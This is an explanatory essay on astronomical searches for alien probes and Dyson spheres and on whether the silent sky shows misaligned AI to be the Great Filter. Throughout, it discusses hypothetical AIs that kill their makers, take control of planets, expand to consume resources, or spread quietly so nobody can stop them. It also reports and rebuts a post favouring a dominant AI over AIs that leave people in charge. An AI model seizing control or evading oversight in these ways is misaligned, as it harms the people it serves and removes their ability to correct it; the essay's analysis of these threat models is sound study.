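Converters around other stars would be detectable by their heat. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that a civilisation could surround its star with a swarm of collectors, which astronomers now call a Dyson sphere. Because the collectors can't destroy the energy in the starlight they use, it eventually leaves as heat. The star would look dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared.

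If a sphere of radius *R* absorbs a star's whole output *L* and radiates it from its outer surface, its temperature is

*T* = (*L* / 4π*R*²σ)<sup>1/4</sup>

where σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant. For a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance, *T* is 394 kelvin, or about 120 °C. Ellery gives the expected range as 200 to 400 kelvin, with the heat strongest at wavelengths of roughly 10 to 20 micrometres.

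A larger sphere is colder and glows at longer wavelengths, so an AI could escape most infrared searches by building its sphere far enough from the star. But a sphere at 30 kelvin would need about 30,000 times the surface area of one at 394 kelvin, and it would give off the same total heat.

### Searching other galaxies

A galaxy full of Dyson spheres would turn most of its starlight into heat. Wright and colleagues set up the Ĝ survey to look for such galaxies with data from WISE, a NASA space telescope that mapped the whole sky in the infrared. The main search, led by Roger Griffith and published in 2015, covered about 100,000 galaxies.

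None of the galaxies in the search was turning more than 85 per cent of its starlight into mid-infrared heat. Only 50 were bright enough in the mid-infrared for the share to be above 50 per cent, and that brightness has a natural explanation. Arp 220, one of the 50, is a pair of merging galaxies in which newly formed stars heat large amounts of dust. Astronomers had written little about 90 of the reddest sources in the search, but most of these also looked like galaxies forming many stars.

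If every galaxy had the same independent chance of being full of Dyson spheres, finding none in 100,000 would put that chance below about 3 in 100,000, with 95 per cent confidence. The limit is weaker if probes cross between galaxies, because they would fill whole groups of neighbouring galaxies, and the sample would amount to far fewer than 100,000 independent tests. We would also have almost no warning of probes spreading at nearly the speed of light.

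The search could not rule out machines that use a tenth of a galaxy's starlight, since ordinary dust can absorb that much. This limit matters little for converters. In the worked cases above, they would cross a galaxy in 6 million to 110 million years, and it could then stay full for billions of years, so fully converted galaxies should be much more common than partly converted ones.

A bigger gap in the search is that it could miss an AI that puts out the stars to save their fuel. Its galaxy would give off little heat or light, so astronomers might detect it only by its gravity.

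### Searching nearby stars

Earlier searches with the infrared space telescopes IRAS and ISO found no Dyson spheres around stars in our galaxy, according to Ellery. Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, combines WISE data with measurements from Gaia, a European satellite that maps the positions and distances of stars.

*Project Hephaistos I* (2022) set upper limits on how common the spheres could be. Among about 270,000 stars within 326 light-years, at most about 1 in 50,000 could have a sphere near 300 kelvin that absorbs 90 per cent of the star's light. For about 290 million stars out to about 16,000 light-years, the limit is weaker, at about 1 in 1,250. The limits are much weaker for less complete spheres, because warm dust around young stars produces a similar infrared excess.

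*Project Hephaistos II* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) then searched about five million stars for individual Dyson sphere candidates and found seven. All were M dwarfs, which are small, cool, red stars. Their extra infrared light matched what spheres at 100 to 275 kelvin would emit if they absorbed 7 to 17 per cent of the starlight.

*Project Hephaistos III* (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the stars themselves were unusual. They had the masses, sizes and compositions of ordinary M dwarfs, and their spectra showed no sign that they were young enough to have thick discs of dust. This left the extra infrared light unexplained.

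Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope have since explained two of the seven candidates, D and E. *Project Hephaistos IV* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) found a dusty background galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. WISE couldn't separate these galaxies from the stars because it blurs together everything within about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres, and within about 12 at 22 micrometres. A Dyson sphere would have appeared less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, so it could not have produced a separate source that far from the star. At 15 micrometres, star D supplies only about 2 per cent of the light and star E about 10 per cent.

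The other candidates probably have similar explanations. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) compared the stars' positions in visible light with the centres of their infrared glow, and searched older images for neighbouring sources. It reports significant contamination for B and C, suggestive evidence for A and marginal evidence for F. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025) studied a radio source at G in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G*. M dwarfs rarely give off steady radio waves that strong, so Zackrisson and colleagues interpret such sources as a sign of an active galaxy in the background. Candidate D showed no obvious contamination in the archives but turned out to have a galaxy behind it, so a clean archival record is weak evidence that a star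 has no background galaxy.

A search of five million stars will pick up very rare coincidences. Chance alignments in about one star per 700,000 would be enough to produce all seven stars on the list.

Even a confirmed partial Dyson sphere would have been a poor match for converters, which would be expected to spread from each star to its neighbours and finish each sphere quickly. Their expansion should therefore produce a large region where nearly every star is dim and surrounded by warm machinery. The candidates are instead scattered around the sky, about 470 to 900 light-years away, among millions of stars with no detected infrared excess.

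### How little an explorer would take

Waste-heat surveys can't detect a probe that makes a few copies and leaves. Without its fuel, Freitas's REPRO weighs about 560,000 tonnes, as much as a rocky asteroid about 75 metres across. An asteroid about 750 metres across contains enough rock for a thousand of them, and the asteroid belt has roughly a million asteroids larger than a kilometre.

The missing fuel would be no easier to notice. Ellery estimates that a Daedalus starship with an added braking stage would need 760,000 tonnes of helium-3. If a probe had taken this from Jupiter, detecting the loss would require measuring the helium-3 in the planet's upper atmosphere to about one part in a trillion.

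Waste from the factory might be more distinctive, but Ellery works through the likely chemistry and concludes that on asteroids it mostly would not be. A replicator has to supply itself, so it would recycle its acids and salts, and it would repair old machines or build them into the next probe. Treating asteroid minerals with acid produces clays, but so do natural processes. Many asteroids are loose piles of rubble, where mining scars would look much like collision damage. A piece of porcelain insulation would be unmistakable if someone found it.

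### Traces on the Moon

Ellery thinks a probe would do most of its building on the Moon, where gravity is strong enough to make materials easy to handle, and would run on nuclear power from lunar thorium. He imagines 1.5 million factory modules, built in six and a half years, that together use three terawatts of electricity and burn almost 4,000 tonnes of thorium a year. Their reactors would leave behind neodymium-144 and barium-137, so unusually little thorium relative to either could be a sign of an old reactor.

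Scientists have already recognised one ancient nuclear reactor from its isotopes. A natural uranium deposit at Oklo in Gabon sustained a chain reaction about 1.8 billion years ago, and the uranium there still contains less uranium-235 than normal because the reaction consumed some of it.

The lunar traces could be hard to find, judging by Ellery's own figures, though he expects them to be widespread. Even 500 years of operation would use about two million of the roughly ten trillion tonnes of thorium in the Moon's crust. That would hardly change the crust's average composition, so the samples would have to come from close to a reactor or its waste.

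Most of the other evidence would disappear over time. Ellery estimates that small impacts would destroy or bury equipment on the lunar surface in about 40 to 80 million years on average. If an expansion front passed through a billion years ago, the surface could show no sign of it now.

He also proposes that a probe might have buried a gift, most obviously a universal constructor, in exchange for the material it took. It might have put the gift among metals from an asteroid impact, where only a species already able to mine the Moon would find it. This gives future miners somewhere to look, but the proposal depends on a sender who cares about fair trade, and a misaligned AI would have no evident reason to leave a gift.

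### How much of the solar system anyone has checked

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Freitas and the astronomer Francisco Valdes looked for nearby probes by photographing the Earth-Moon Lagrange points. A small object can keep a nearly fixed position relative to both bodies there, so a probe might be stationed at one to observe Earth. They found no artefacts, but the search could detect only objects bright enough to appear on their plates, and it did not cover the asteroid belt.

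In 2012 Jacob Haqq-Misra and Ravi Kopparapu examined how much one can conclude from the failure to find artefacts across the solar system. As Ellery reports, they concluded that space missions had searched only a limited volume in enough detail to reveal an object about 10 metres across, so it is unsurprising that nobody has found a probe of that size.

Suppose the probability that an artefact is somewhere in the solar system was *p* before anyone looked, and that searchers have properly checked a share *s* of the places where it might equally well be. If they find nothing, the probability becomes

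*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

If *p* was one half and *s* is 1 per cent, the probability falls only from 50 to 49.7 per cent. Lowering it to 1 per cent would require searching 99 per cent of the places.

The Moon is the best-searched place beyond the Earth. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed it at half-metre resolution, and Ellery considers the maps good enough to rule out artefacts on the surface. That is convincing for a large base but less so for small objects, which a person or program has to pick out of an enormous number of images. One program flagged the Apollo 15 lander as unusual, and others flagged known landing and crash sites, but these tests covered only a few areas. A different automated method marked parts of Mars as possibly artificial, so anything a program flags would still need checking.

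Asteroids are a much larger gap in the search. Spacecraft have seen only about twenty up close. A probe hiding on one of the others could run a fair amount of machinery without standing out. An asteroid one kilometre across in the main belt intercepts about 136 megawatts of sunlight, so a two-megawatt factory would add less than 2 per cent to the heat the asteroid gives off.

Ellery estimates that even probes that hide and watch would have to repair themselves every few centuries and would use lunar materials to do it, but nobody has seen the launchers and power stations this would require. Perhaps no such probes are working, or they might rebuild their factories only when they need them, which by his figures would take less than seven years.

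### The quiet expansion filter

Ivliev (2026), in the conceptual preprint *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that machine industry could spread between the stars and still be hard to notice. He considers civilisations whose AI can run, repair and extend industry away from the home planet with little help from living beings. He guesses that humans are 50 to 200 years from reaching that point.

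Beyond it, he thinks, sending probes becomes too cheap and too useful for everyone to refuse. A 10-kilogram probe at 0.01*c* has about 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules of kinetic energy, and a civilisation could send one to each of about 10,000 stars within 100 light-years by launching one a year for 10,000 years. The probes would carry archives, genetic information and instruments, as a backup in case of disaster at home. Ivliev expresses the case for them as

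*pV* > *c*

where *V* is the value the civilisation places on its survival and knowledge, *p* is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy everything in one place, and *c* is the cost of the backups. As written, this assumes that the backups would work, but if *c* is tiny, even an unreliable backup could be worth having.

He expects the spread to be quiet because none of these purposes needs much matter or energy. The probes would be small, lie dormant for long periods and make a limited number of copies. The signs of them would then be inactive objects on the Moon or among the asteroids, and galaxies full of waste heat would be rare or absent.

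This is plausible for senders who want backups, since each extra backup is worth less than the last. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, three backups reduce the chance of losing everything to one in a thousand, and a million more would add almost nothing. But a paperclip maximiser would value the millionth star about as much as the first. Leaving a Sun-like star unused for a year would waste far more energy than launching a probe to it would use.

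Ivliev writes that "rationality is goal-relative", and his argument for quietness doesn't carry over to a goal that uses all matter. A maximiser with such a goal might spread quietly at first, so that nobody could stop it before it was well established. But it would eventually have to use what it had reached, and its waste heat would then be visible. Permanent quiet would make sense only if it feared someone powerful enough to punish it for being seen. That fear would explain the silent sky only if it restrained every maximiser and the feared power could act throughout the galaxy without being conspicuous itself.

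The hypothesis fits an unambitious AI better, since such an AI might send out at most a few small probes to observe. We would then learn nothing from the infrared surveys about how many such AIs had existed.

Ivliev's preferred explanation for the silence is that no old civilisation within reach of us ever crossed the threshold, since otherwise its quiet probes should be here. But he also says that searches for artefacts remain underdeveloped and that a small inactive probe could be very hard to detect. If so, the failure to find one is still poor evidence that none came, and gives his explanation little support.

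### What the evidence covers

The table sorts the possibilities by how strongly current observations count against them. The first row assumes the machines double in mass every 500 years.

| Possibility | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A converter at work in the solar system for more than about 31,000 years | The Earth and asteroids are intact | Excluded |
| A galaxy among the 100,000 in the Ĝ search that turns over 85 per cent of its starlight into mid-infrared heat | None found | Excluded |
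| Spheres near 300 kelvin that absorb 90 per cent of the light of more than 1 in 50,000 stars within 326 light-years | Upper limit from *Project Hephaistos I* | Excluded |
| A large base on the Moon's surface today | Orbital photographs show none | Excluded |
| Partial Dyson spheres around nearby stars | Two of seven candidates have background galaxies, and the other five show some sign of contamination | Weakly disfavoured |
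| A small artefact on the Moon's surface or at an Earth-Moon Lagrange point | Limited searches have found none | Weakly disfavoured |
| Explorers that took a little material long ago | Recycling, impacts and burial could have removed the traces | Open |
| Small probes among the asteroids, or artefacts buried on the Moon | Hardly anyone has looked | Open |
| Very cold Dyson spheres, or galaxies whose stars an AI has put out | Mid-infrared surveys would miss them | Open |

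## What the silence implies about AI as the Great Filter

Several writers have proposed that AI is the Great Filter. On this view, technological species are fairly common, but nearly all of them build an AI that destroys them before they can spread to other stars. But an AI able to destroy a civilisation might then spread to other stars itself, and astronomers have seen no sign of that either.

### The case for AI as the filter

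Bostrom (2008) listed AI among the possible late filters in *Where Are They?*. He considered natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes poor candidates, because a few lucky civilisations would escape them and could then colonise the universe. A technology could be the filter if practically every advanced civilisation discovered it and the discovery almost always ended in disaster, two conditions that *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) quotes. Any species with computers would plausibly try to make them more intelligent, so most of the argument is about whether disaster nearly always follows.

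In *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, written for the US intelligence agencies, Bailey (2023) arrives at AI largely by elimination. He cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any one year, and probably less than 1 in 87,000. Climate change is slow enough for an intelligent species to respond. Nuclear weapons take rare expertise to build, and fear of retaliation has so far kept their owners from a nuclear war. But AI is spreading fast, and nobody fully understands how it works. Bailey compares advanced AI to a second intelligent species on the same planet, and notes that the Neanderthals died out after modern humans arrived. He doesn't expect greater intelligence to make an AI friendlier, because an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal (Bostrom's orthogonality thesis).

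Bailey rejects an early filter because it would make the Earth an exceptional planet. But anyone asking about the filter must live on a planet where intelligent life evolved, however rare such planets are, so our living on one doesn't show that they are common. It is also hard to see how AI as he describes it could be the filter. He expects AIs to compete for resources, perhaps including the Earth's, and suggests that the filter may be an AI "now moving through the cosmos" and killing any living competitors that reveal themselves. Such an AI would be sending out deadly probes of the kind Brin described, and if it also wanted resources, it should be conspicuous.

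The astronomer Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, gives a more detailed version, in which two technologies are in a race. AI improves quickly because it depends mostly on data and computing, while energy, materials and the human body limit how fast a species can settle other planets. A species with colonies on several planets could lose one to an AI and learn from the loss, but Garrett expects AI to arrive first everywhere. Rival powers might then give AI control of their weapons and accidentally start a nuclear war that moves too fast for anyone to stop. Or a superintelligent AI might decide that its makers waste energy and space, and kill them with an engineered virus.

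Garrett concludes that technological civilisations last only 100 to 200 years. He puts this lifetime, *L*, into the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are detectable by radio now. The equation multiplies *L* by the rate at which stars form and by a series of fractions. With optimistic values for the fractions, the result is 0.01*L*, or one or two civilisations. Radio telescopes see only a small part of the sky at once, so they would probably miss them.

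This accounts for the lack of radio signals but not for the lack of probes. The same values imply that a new civilisation appears every hundred years, or about 50 million in the past five billion years. If each civilisation, including its AI, had more than about a 1 in 72 million chance of starting a visible wave of probes, the odds would favour at least one having done so. Garrett accepts that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread across the galaxy. He takes the absence of such civilisations as further evidence of a filter that stops everyone, machines included. A nuclear war could stop both the makers and their AI if it came before the AI could run its own factories, but the engineered virus would kill only the makers and leave the AI in control of the planet.

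Ivliev agrees with Garrett that AI is dangerous, but argues that once a civilisation has survived the danger and its industry can run itself, it is hard to explain why the civilisation would not send out at least a few quiet probes. He also disputes Popov's 2026 proposal that AI acts as a "rationality filter", which stops expansion without killing anyone. Ivliev accepts Popov's view that much of the human urge to conquer space is a desire for prestige, which AI might not share, but argues that AIs could still have rational reasons to send probes, such as preserving life and knowledge.

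### An expanding AI gets through the filter

The standard reply to the idea that AI is the filter dates from November 2010. On 4 November, Hanson warned in *Beware Future Filters* of a coming disaster that would destroy our ability or inclination to use the resources we see in the sky. He added that it "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible", a remark Gregory Lewis quotes in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*. The next day, the researcher Katja Grace published *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*. Her title refers to an AI that takes over everything it could ever reach, even by travelling at the speed of light.

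The reply follows from Hanson's definition of the filter. A planet gets through when something from it expands visibly through space, and an AI that kills its makers and takes over the galaxy does that. Grace further argued in a companion post, *SIA says AI is no big threat*, that if humans are about to set off such an expansion, the whole filter would lie behind us. An earlier AI would already have rearranged everything, so humans must be almost the first in their part of the universe to reach this point.

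Lewis started from Hanson's aside in a post titled *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for unfriendly AI), which was on the discussion forum LessWrong by December 2012. People who worried about AI did not regard it as an attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the danger from AI, commented that as far as he knew nobody there had ever thought unfriendly AI could be the Great Filter. He thought unfriendly AI makes the Great Filter harder to explain. A later comment in the discussion offered the guess that the true explanation was some hidden reason why civilisations are rare.

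Scott Alexander repeated the point in 2014 in *Don't Fear the Filter*. He also argued that global warming could not stop 999,999,999 civilisations in every billion, because some would reach space before they ruined their planets. That same year Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg's co-author on the six-hours paper, argued briefly that an AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must act before a species develops AI. If AI is easy to build, he reasoned, humans have nearly reached that point, and the filter must be behind us. Armstrong left out a danger that strikes between our present stage and AI. But if AI is only decades away, that danger would have to stop almost every species within a few decades.

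### How surprising the silence would be

A short calculation shows how much the silence can tell us. Let *N* be the average number of civilisations that we would expect to have reached the stage of building AI early enough, and near enough, for their probes to have arrived. Because it is an average, *N* can be less than one. Let *p* be the chance that each of these civilisations ends in misaligned AI, and let *q*, as in the single-probe argument, be the chance that such an AI starts a wave we would have noticed. The expected number of noticeable waves is then *Npq*. If civilisations arise independently of one another, the chance that there have been none is

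*P*(silence) = e<sup>−*Npq*</sup>

Suppose *N* is 1,000, *p* is one half and *q* is one in a hundred. We would then expect five waves, and the chance of a silent sky would be e<sup>−5</sup>, or about 0.7 per cent. Now suppose *N* is 0.01, which means the chance of even one such civilisation was about one in a hundred. With the same *p* and *q*, the chance of silence is 99.995 per cent. AI is equally deadly in both cases, since it takes control of half the civilisations that build it.

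By the same formula, the strength of silence as evidence about *p* depends partly on *N*. If *N* is 1,000 and *q* is one in a hundred, the chance of silence is about 37 per cent when *p* is 0.1, but only 0.012 per cent when *p* is 0.9. Silence would therefore favour the lower value by about 3,000 to one. If *N* is 0.01 instead, silence is almost certain at either value of *p*, so it does not help to choose between them.

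### Civilisations that keep control of their AI

This calculation assumes that a civilisation leaves the sky empty unless a misaligned AI takes it over. But some civilisations would presumably succeed in building AIs that do what they want, and might use them to send out probes. For simplicity, suppose that every civilisation either ends in misaligned AI or survives with its AI under control, and that each survivor has a chance *r* of starting a wave we would have noticed. Then

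*P*(silence) = e<sup>−*N*[*pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*]</sup> = e<sup>−*N*[*r* + *p*(*q* − *r*)]</sup>

In the last form, *p* appears only in the term *p*(*q* − *r*). If *q* equals *r*, that term is zero, and the chance of silence is e<sup>−*Nr*</sup> whatever *p* is. An astronomer who finds no probes would then learn that launches are rare, but not whether living beings or misaligned AIs usually end up in charge.

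If *q* and *r* differ, the direction of the evidence depends on which is larger. The table takes *N* as 1,000.

| Chance that a misaligned AI expands (*q*) | Chance that a survivor expands (*r*) | Chance of silence if *p* = 0.1 | Chance of silence if *p* = 0.9 | What silence favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 37% | 0.012% | Low *p*, by about 3,000 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0045% | 0.0045% | Neither |
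| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011% | 15% | High *p*, by about 1,300 to 1 |

Garrett and Bailey's argument depends on something like the bottom row, where misaligned AIs are much less likely to expand than the civilisations they replace. In that case the silence would be evidence that AI usually replaces its makers, and Garrett and Bailey's pessimism would be justified. Misaligned AIs might be unambitious or might break down, which would make *q* small. But *r* might be small too, because surviving civilisations, unlike a paperclip maximiser, might be content to stay home or might take care to leave inhabited planets alone as they spread. Nobody knows enough about alien civilisations or their AIs to say whether *q* or *r* is larger.

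### Why the silence may mostly be evidence that civilisations are rare

A silent sky counts against a large expected number of waves, *N*[*pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*], but doesn't show which of the four quantities keeps that number low. In general, our estimate should change most for the quantity we were least sure of beforehand. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord showed how uncertain *N* is in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*.

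Sandberg and his co-authors criticised people who use the Drake equation for putting in one best guess for each factor and treating the product as a reasonable estimate. They illustrated the mistake with nine made-up factors whose product is the chance that a star has a civilisation. Each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2 with equal probability. Using the average value of 0.1 for all nine gives one civilisation per billion stars, so a galaxy of a hundred billion stars should have about 100, and the chance of its having none is about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. But when they repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty in about 21 per cent of cases. A few low values are enough to make the product tiny, while a small number of very crowded galaxies keep the average high.

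"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" then replaced the invented ranges with ones based on published estimates and on what scientists know about each step. The origin of life was by far the most uncertain step, with plausible rates that differ by many powers of ten. After accounting for the failure to find anyone, the paper put the chance that we are alone at between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the galaxy, and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe. If these estimates are right, an empty sky is not very surprising and needs no special explanation from AI or anything else.

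Some made-up numbers illustrate how the silence affects estimates of *p*. Suppose that *N* is equally likely to have any order of magnitude from 10<sup>−20</sup> to a million, and that *p* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.005. Let *q* be 0.01 and *r* be zero, which makes the silence as informative about *p* as possible for that *q*. The silence then reduces the probability that *N* is over 1,000 from about 12 per cent to about 2 per cent, but it reduces the probability that *p* is 0.5 only from 50 to 48 per cent. The two values of *p* give noticeably different probabilities of silence only if *N* is in the hundreds or more, and most of the range is far below that.

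Someone who was already sure that *N* was 1,000 would have to change their mind much more. With the same values for *p*, *q* and *r*, the silence would reduce the probability that *p* is 0.5 from 50 per cent to 0.7 per cent. There are some grounds for expecting a large *N*. If Mills and colleagues are right that evolution had no hard steps, species like ours could be common. And if probes can cross between galaxies at 0.1*c*, around 700,000 galaxies are near enough to count. That would raise *N* by nearly six powers of ten, but the uncertainty about the origin of life is much larger.

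Discovering that life began independently on Mars, which Hanson would count as bad news, could settle much of this by ruling out the lowest estimates of how often life begins. The silence would then be much stronger evidence about *p*, *q* and *r*, unless some later step in evolution turned out to be as rare as those estimates had made the origin of life.

### A late filter and a dangerous AI

Lewis pointed out a tension between two common fears, that the filter lies ahead of us and that misaligned AI is the greatest danger we face. If the filter is ahead, many civilisations have reached our stage, and the silence means that very few of them can have ended in an AI that expands. If civilisations at our stage usually do end that way, very few can have reached it, and the filter must be mostly behind us. A person can reasonably worry about both, but the more confident they are of one, the less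 they should believe the other. This applies only to AIs that would expand visibly, so an AI that stayed small could still be a late filter.

A commenter on Lewis's post concluded from this that if there is a late filter and AI is not it, some danger that nobody has identified must be more likely to stop us than runaway AI. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* proposes that the filter could be self-copying microbes or tiny machines released by a single person, which would leave the sky empty. If a million people could release them, and each had a one in a billion chance of doing so in any year, half of all civilisations would be gone after about 700 years. Only one in 10<sup>24</sup> would still be broadcasting after 56,000 years, and there are about 10<sup>24</sup> stars in the visible universe.

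This danger would do more to silence radio transmitters than to prevent probe launches. At the same rate, about 37 per cent of civilisations would survive for a thousand years, and any that sent out a successful probe in that time would have got through the filter. To stop nearly all civilisations from launching one, the danger would have to be much greater per year, or probes would have to take many thousands of years to develop.

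*When two existential risks are better than one* (Miller, 2019) starts from the same conflict between the two fears. Miller, an economist, concludes that good evidence for both dangers might give humanity more hope than good evidence for only one, because at most one of the dangers can be real. Sandberg cited the article in a public exchange on the subject in June 2026.

For example, suppose we start with equal odds on three possibilities: a late filter that is certain to stop us, a dangerous AI that we have an even chance of surviving, and neither danger. Evidence that makes the filter ten times as likely relative to the alternatives leaves us with a 12.5 per cent chance of survival. If we then find equally strong evidence that AI is dangerous, our chance rises to about 29 per cent, because the danger we might survive is now as likely as the one we can't. But if we had started with the evidence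 about AI, our chance would have been 50 per cent, and the evidence for the filter would have lowered it to the same 29 per cent. In this example, evidence for both dangers is good news only for people who already believed in the filter.

Grace argues that the empty sky shows expansion from a planet is very rare, and that some of that rarity may be due to steps we have not yet taken. This makes it somewhat less likely that humans will spread through space peacefully, as well as less likely that an AI we build will get rid of us and then spread. Grace thinks the second effect is much stronger under the self-indication assumption, one of several disputed rules for reasoning from our own existence.

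Belief in a late filter also makes it harder to know what to do. Garrett concludes that governments should regulate AI strictly and that humans should hurry to settle other planets. These may be good ideas, but if the filter has stopped nearly every species, it has probably stopped many that thought of them too. Carl Shulman made the general point in 2012 that if there is a late filter, our adopting a plan to avoid it is strong evidence that the plan does not work, unless we have reason to think that hardly any other species would have tried it. The case for regulating AI is simpler if the filter is behind us and a careful species could survive the danger.

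### Whether the silence should reassure us

AI could be very dangerous to us even if it is not the main late filter, since it may have destroyed few other civilisations only because hardly any have existed. In Lewis's example, a planet has a one in a googol (10<sup>100</sup>) chance of producing intelligent life, and an intelligent species has a one in ten chance of getting through the arrival of advanced AI safely. The sky would then be empty because intelligent life is so rare, but a species that did develop advanced AI would still face a nine in ten chance of disaster.

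Even so, Lewis thought the silence was substantial evidence that AI makes up a smaller share of the total risk to humanity than we would otherwise think. This holds only to the extent that one believes in a late filter. If there is one, the unknown danger makes up more of the total risk, so AI's share could shrink even if AI were as dangerous as before.

*What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a LessWrong post from 1 November 2010, drew the stronger conclusion three days before Hanson's aside. The post argued that if life is not unique to the Earth, we should see traces of other technological civilisations, and especially of paperclip maximisers using up the resources of space. Since we see none, it concluded, unfriendly AI might not be the most dangerous risk we face. This argument depends mostly on the condition about life. Life could be common and civilisations still so rare that *N*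 is far below one, in which case the absence of paperclip maximisers would be no reason to worry less about unfriendly AI.

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a LessWrong post from 2026, similarly treats the lack of visible evidence in the sky as a reason to think that fears of AI are exaggerated. It appeals to Copernicus, after whom astronomers named the principle that the Earth is not in a special position. But the principle doesn't imply that many other species have built AI before us, which the conclusion requires. Humans could be typical of the species that reach this stage even if there has been only one such species for every billion galaxies.

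The silence is evidence that AI is less of a threat to us only if three things are true. First, many civilisations near enough for us to notice any expansion built AI before us. Second, their misaligned AIs were more likely to expand noticeably than whatever would otherwise have become of those civilisations. Third, humans are similar enough to them that what happened to them is a guide to what could happen to us. Even then, the evidence is reassuring only about AIs ambitious enough to expand.

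Another post from 2026, *The Fermi paradox implies domination*, argues from the silence that something must force civilisations to stay small. It says the best candidate is a dominant AI, because it could have one stable set of preferences and impose them on everyone. The AI might persuade people not to expand, wipe them out, or, most likely in the post's view, prevent them from leaving. The post argues that if AIs that merely helped people pursue their own ambitions reliably led to a good future, "the sky would look different". It therefore advises researchers to put less effort into building helpful AIs that leave people in charge, and more into making sure that the AI that takes control is humane.

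One commenter objected that whether AIs dominate living beings is a separate question, since we see no large civilisations of AIs either. The reply was that without domination, the silence needs two explanations, one for why living civilisations stay small and one for why their AIs do. That is a fair point about any single planet, but applying it to thousands of planets commits the monocultural fallacy, because the post's reasons for staying small, such as thinking expansion dangerous or immoral, might not persuade every dominant AI.

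The argument also depends on there having been many such planets. The post dismisses the alternative because humans may well be early but are unlikely to be the first. But even if humans were not the first in the universe, the sky would look empty if nobody near us reached our stage long before we did, which is quite likely on the estimates of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord. Treating the silence as a reason to give up on AIs that leave people in charge would risk a great deal on the assumption that *N* is large.

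## What we can infer when a probe's arrival would have prevented us

A silent sky is ordinary evidence about probes only if we could also have existed to see them. If a paperclip maximiser's probes had reached the solar system a billion years ago, they would have used up the Earth, and humans would never have evolved. Observers like us can exist only where no such probe has come, whether probes have filled a millionth of the universe or nearly all of it. According to this objection, our presence on an intact planet is no evidence of how common the probes are. Similarly, someone who telephones houses to ask whether they burned down last night will reach only houses that didn't, however many fires there were.

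Philosophers call this an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because people can gather evidence only in places where they exist. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) applied the idea to several ways the Earth might be destroyed, including the arrival of hostile robots that colonise space. They argued that even if something sterilised the average cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years, any observers would still find that their own planet had survived.

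The objection applies only to probes that would have stopped humans from evolving. An explorer that mined a few asteroids and left would not have, so the failure to find its traces is ordinary evidence, limited only by how well people have looked. The objection matters most for converters, the probes we would expect an ambitious misaligned AI to send.

### Fronts that arrive soon after their light

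We might still see converters at work elsewhere before they reached us. How long we could watch them depends on their speed. If a front starts *d* light-years away and moves at a fraction β of the speed of light, its light takes *d* years to arrive and the front takes *d*/β years. The warning time in years is therefore

*d*(1/β − 1)

If a front approached from 50,000 light-years away, we would have 450,000 years of warning at 0.1*c* and 50,000 years at 0.5*c*, but only about 505 years at 0.99*c*. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* pointed out that a front at 0.999*c* could cross the whole galaxy only 100 years behind its light. People have searched for waste heat for only a few decades, so such a front could already be on its way without our having seen it.

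*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) gives a formula for the effect of probe speed across the whole universe. Of all the launches whose light has had time to reach us, a share β³ would also have had time to get probes here, where β is the probes' speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The remaining 1 − β³ would be visible to us while their probes were still on the way. This visible share is 99.9 per cent of launches at 0.1*c*, 87.5 per cent at 0.5*c* and only 3 per cent at 0.99*c*.

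The selection effect therefore can't explain why we see no slow fronts. If fronts at 0.5*c* were common enough for one, on average, to have reached us by now, we should also expect about seven that had not. Our existence guarantees that none has arrived, but not that the other seven are missing from the sky. The searches for waste heat are evidence against fronts being this common, unless the visible changes lag far behind the first probes.

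### Why our late arrival matters

If fronts are fast, it is hard to explain why anyone would see an empty sky as late as we do. As fronts fill the universe, they leave less room for newcomers, so most civilisations with empty skies should arise early, while fronts are still rare. Kipping's formula implies that a universe that is 99.9 per cent full today would have been half full about five billion years ago, before the Earth formed. Another commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* made this reply, and added that it holds whether one counts the observers who see what we see or asks what share of all observers they make up. But the argument assumes that civilisations could have arisen much earlier than ours.

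Tegmark and Bostrom used the same idea to limit how often catastrophes can happen. They took an estimate of when habitable planets formed and worked out how those dates would be distributed among survivors' planets if something sterilised regions of space at random. The more frequent the catastrophes, the earlier a typical survivor's planet would have formed. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late enough to rule out an average gap between catastrophes of less than 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence, and less than 1.1 billion years with 99.9 per cent confidence.

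In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, the physicist Adrian Kent objected that this inference works only if a catastrophe also prevents new planets from forming in the region. If it destroys only existing planets, a planet's chance of surviving its first 4.5 billion years is the same whenever it forms, so we can infer nothing about the risk from the Earth's formation date. He thought hostile robots would be more likely to colonise existing planets than to wait aeons in case a new one formed.

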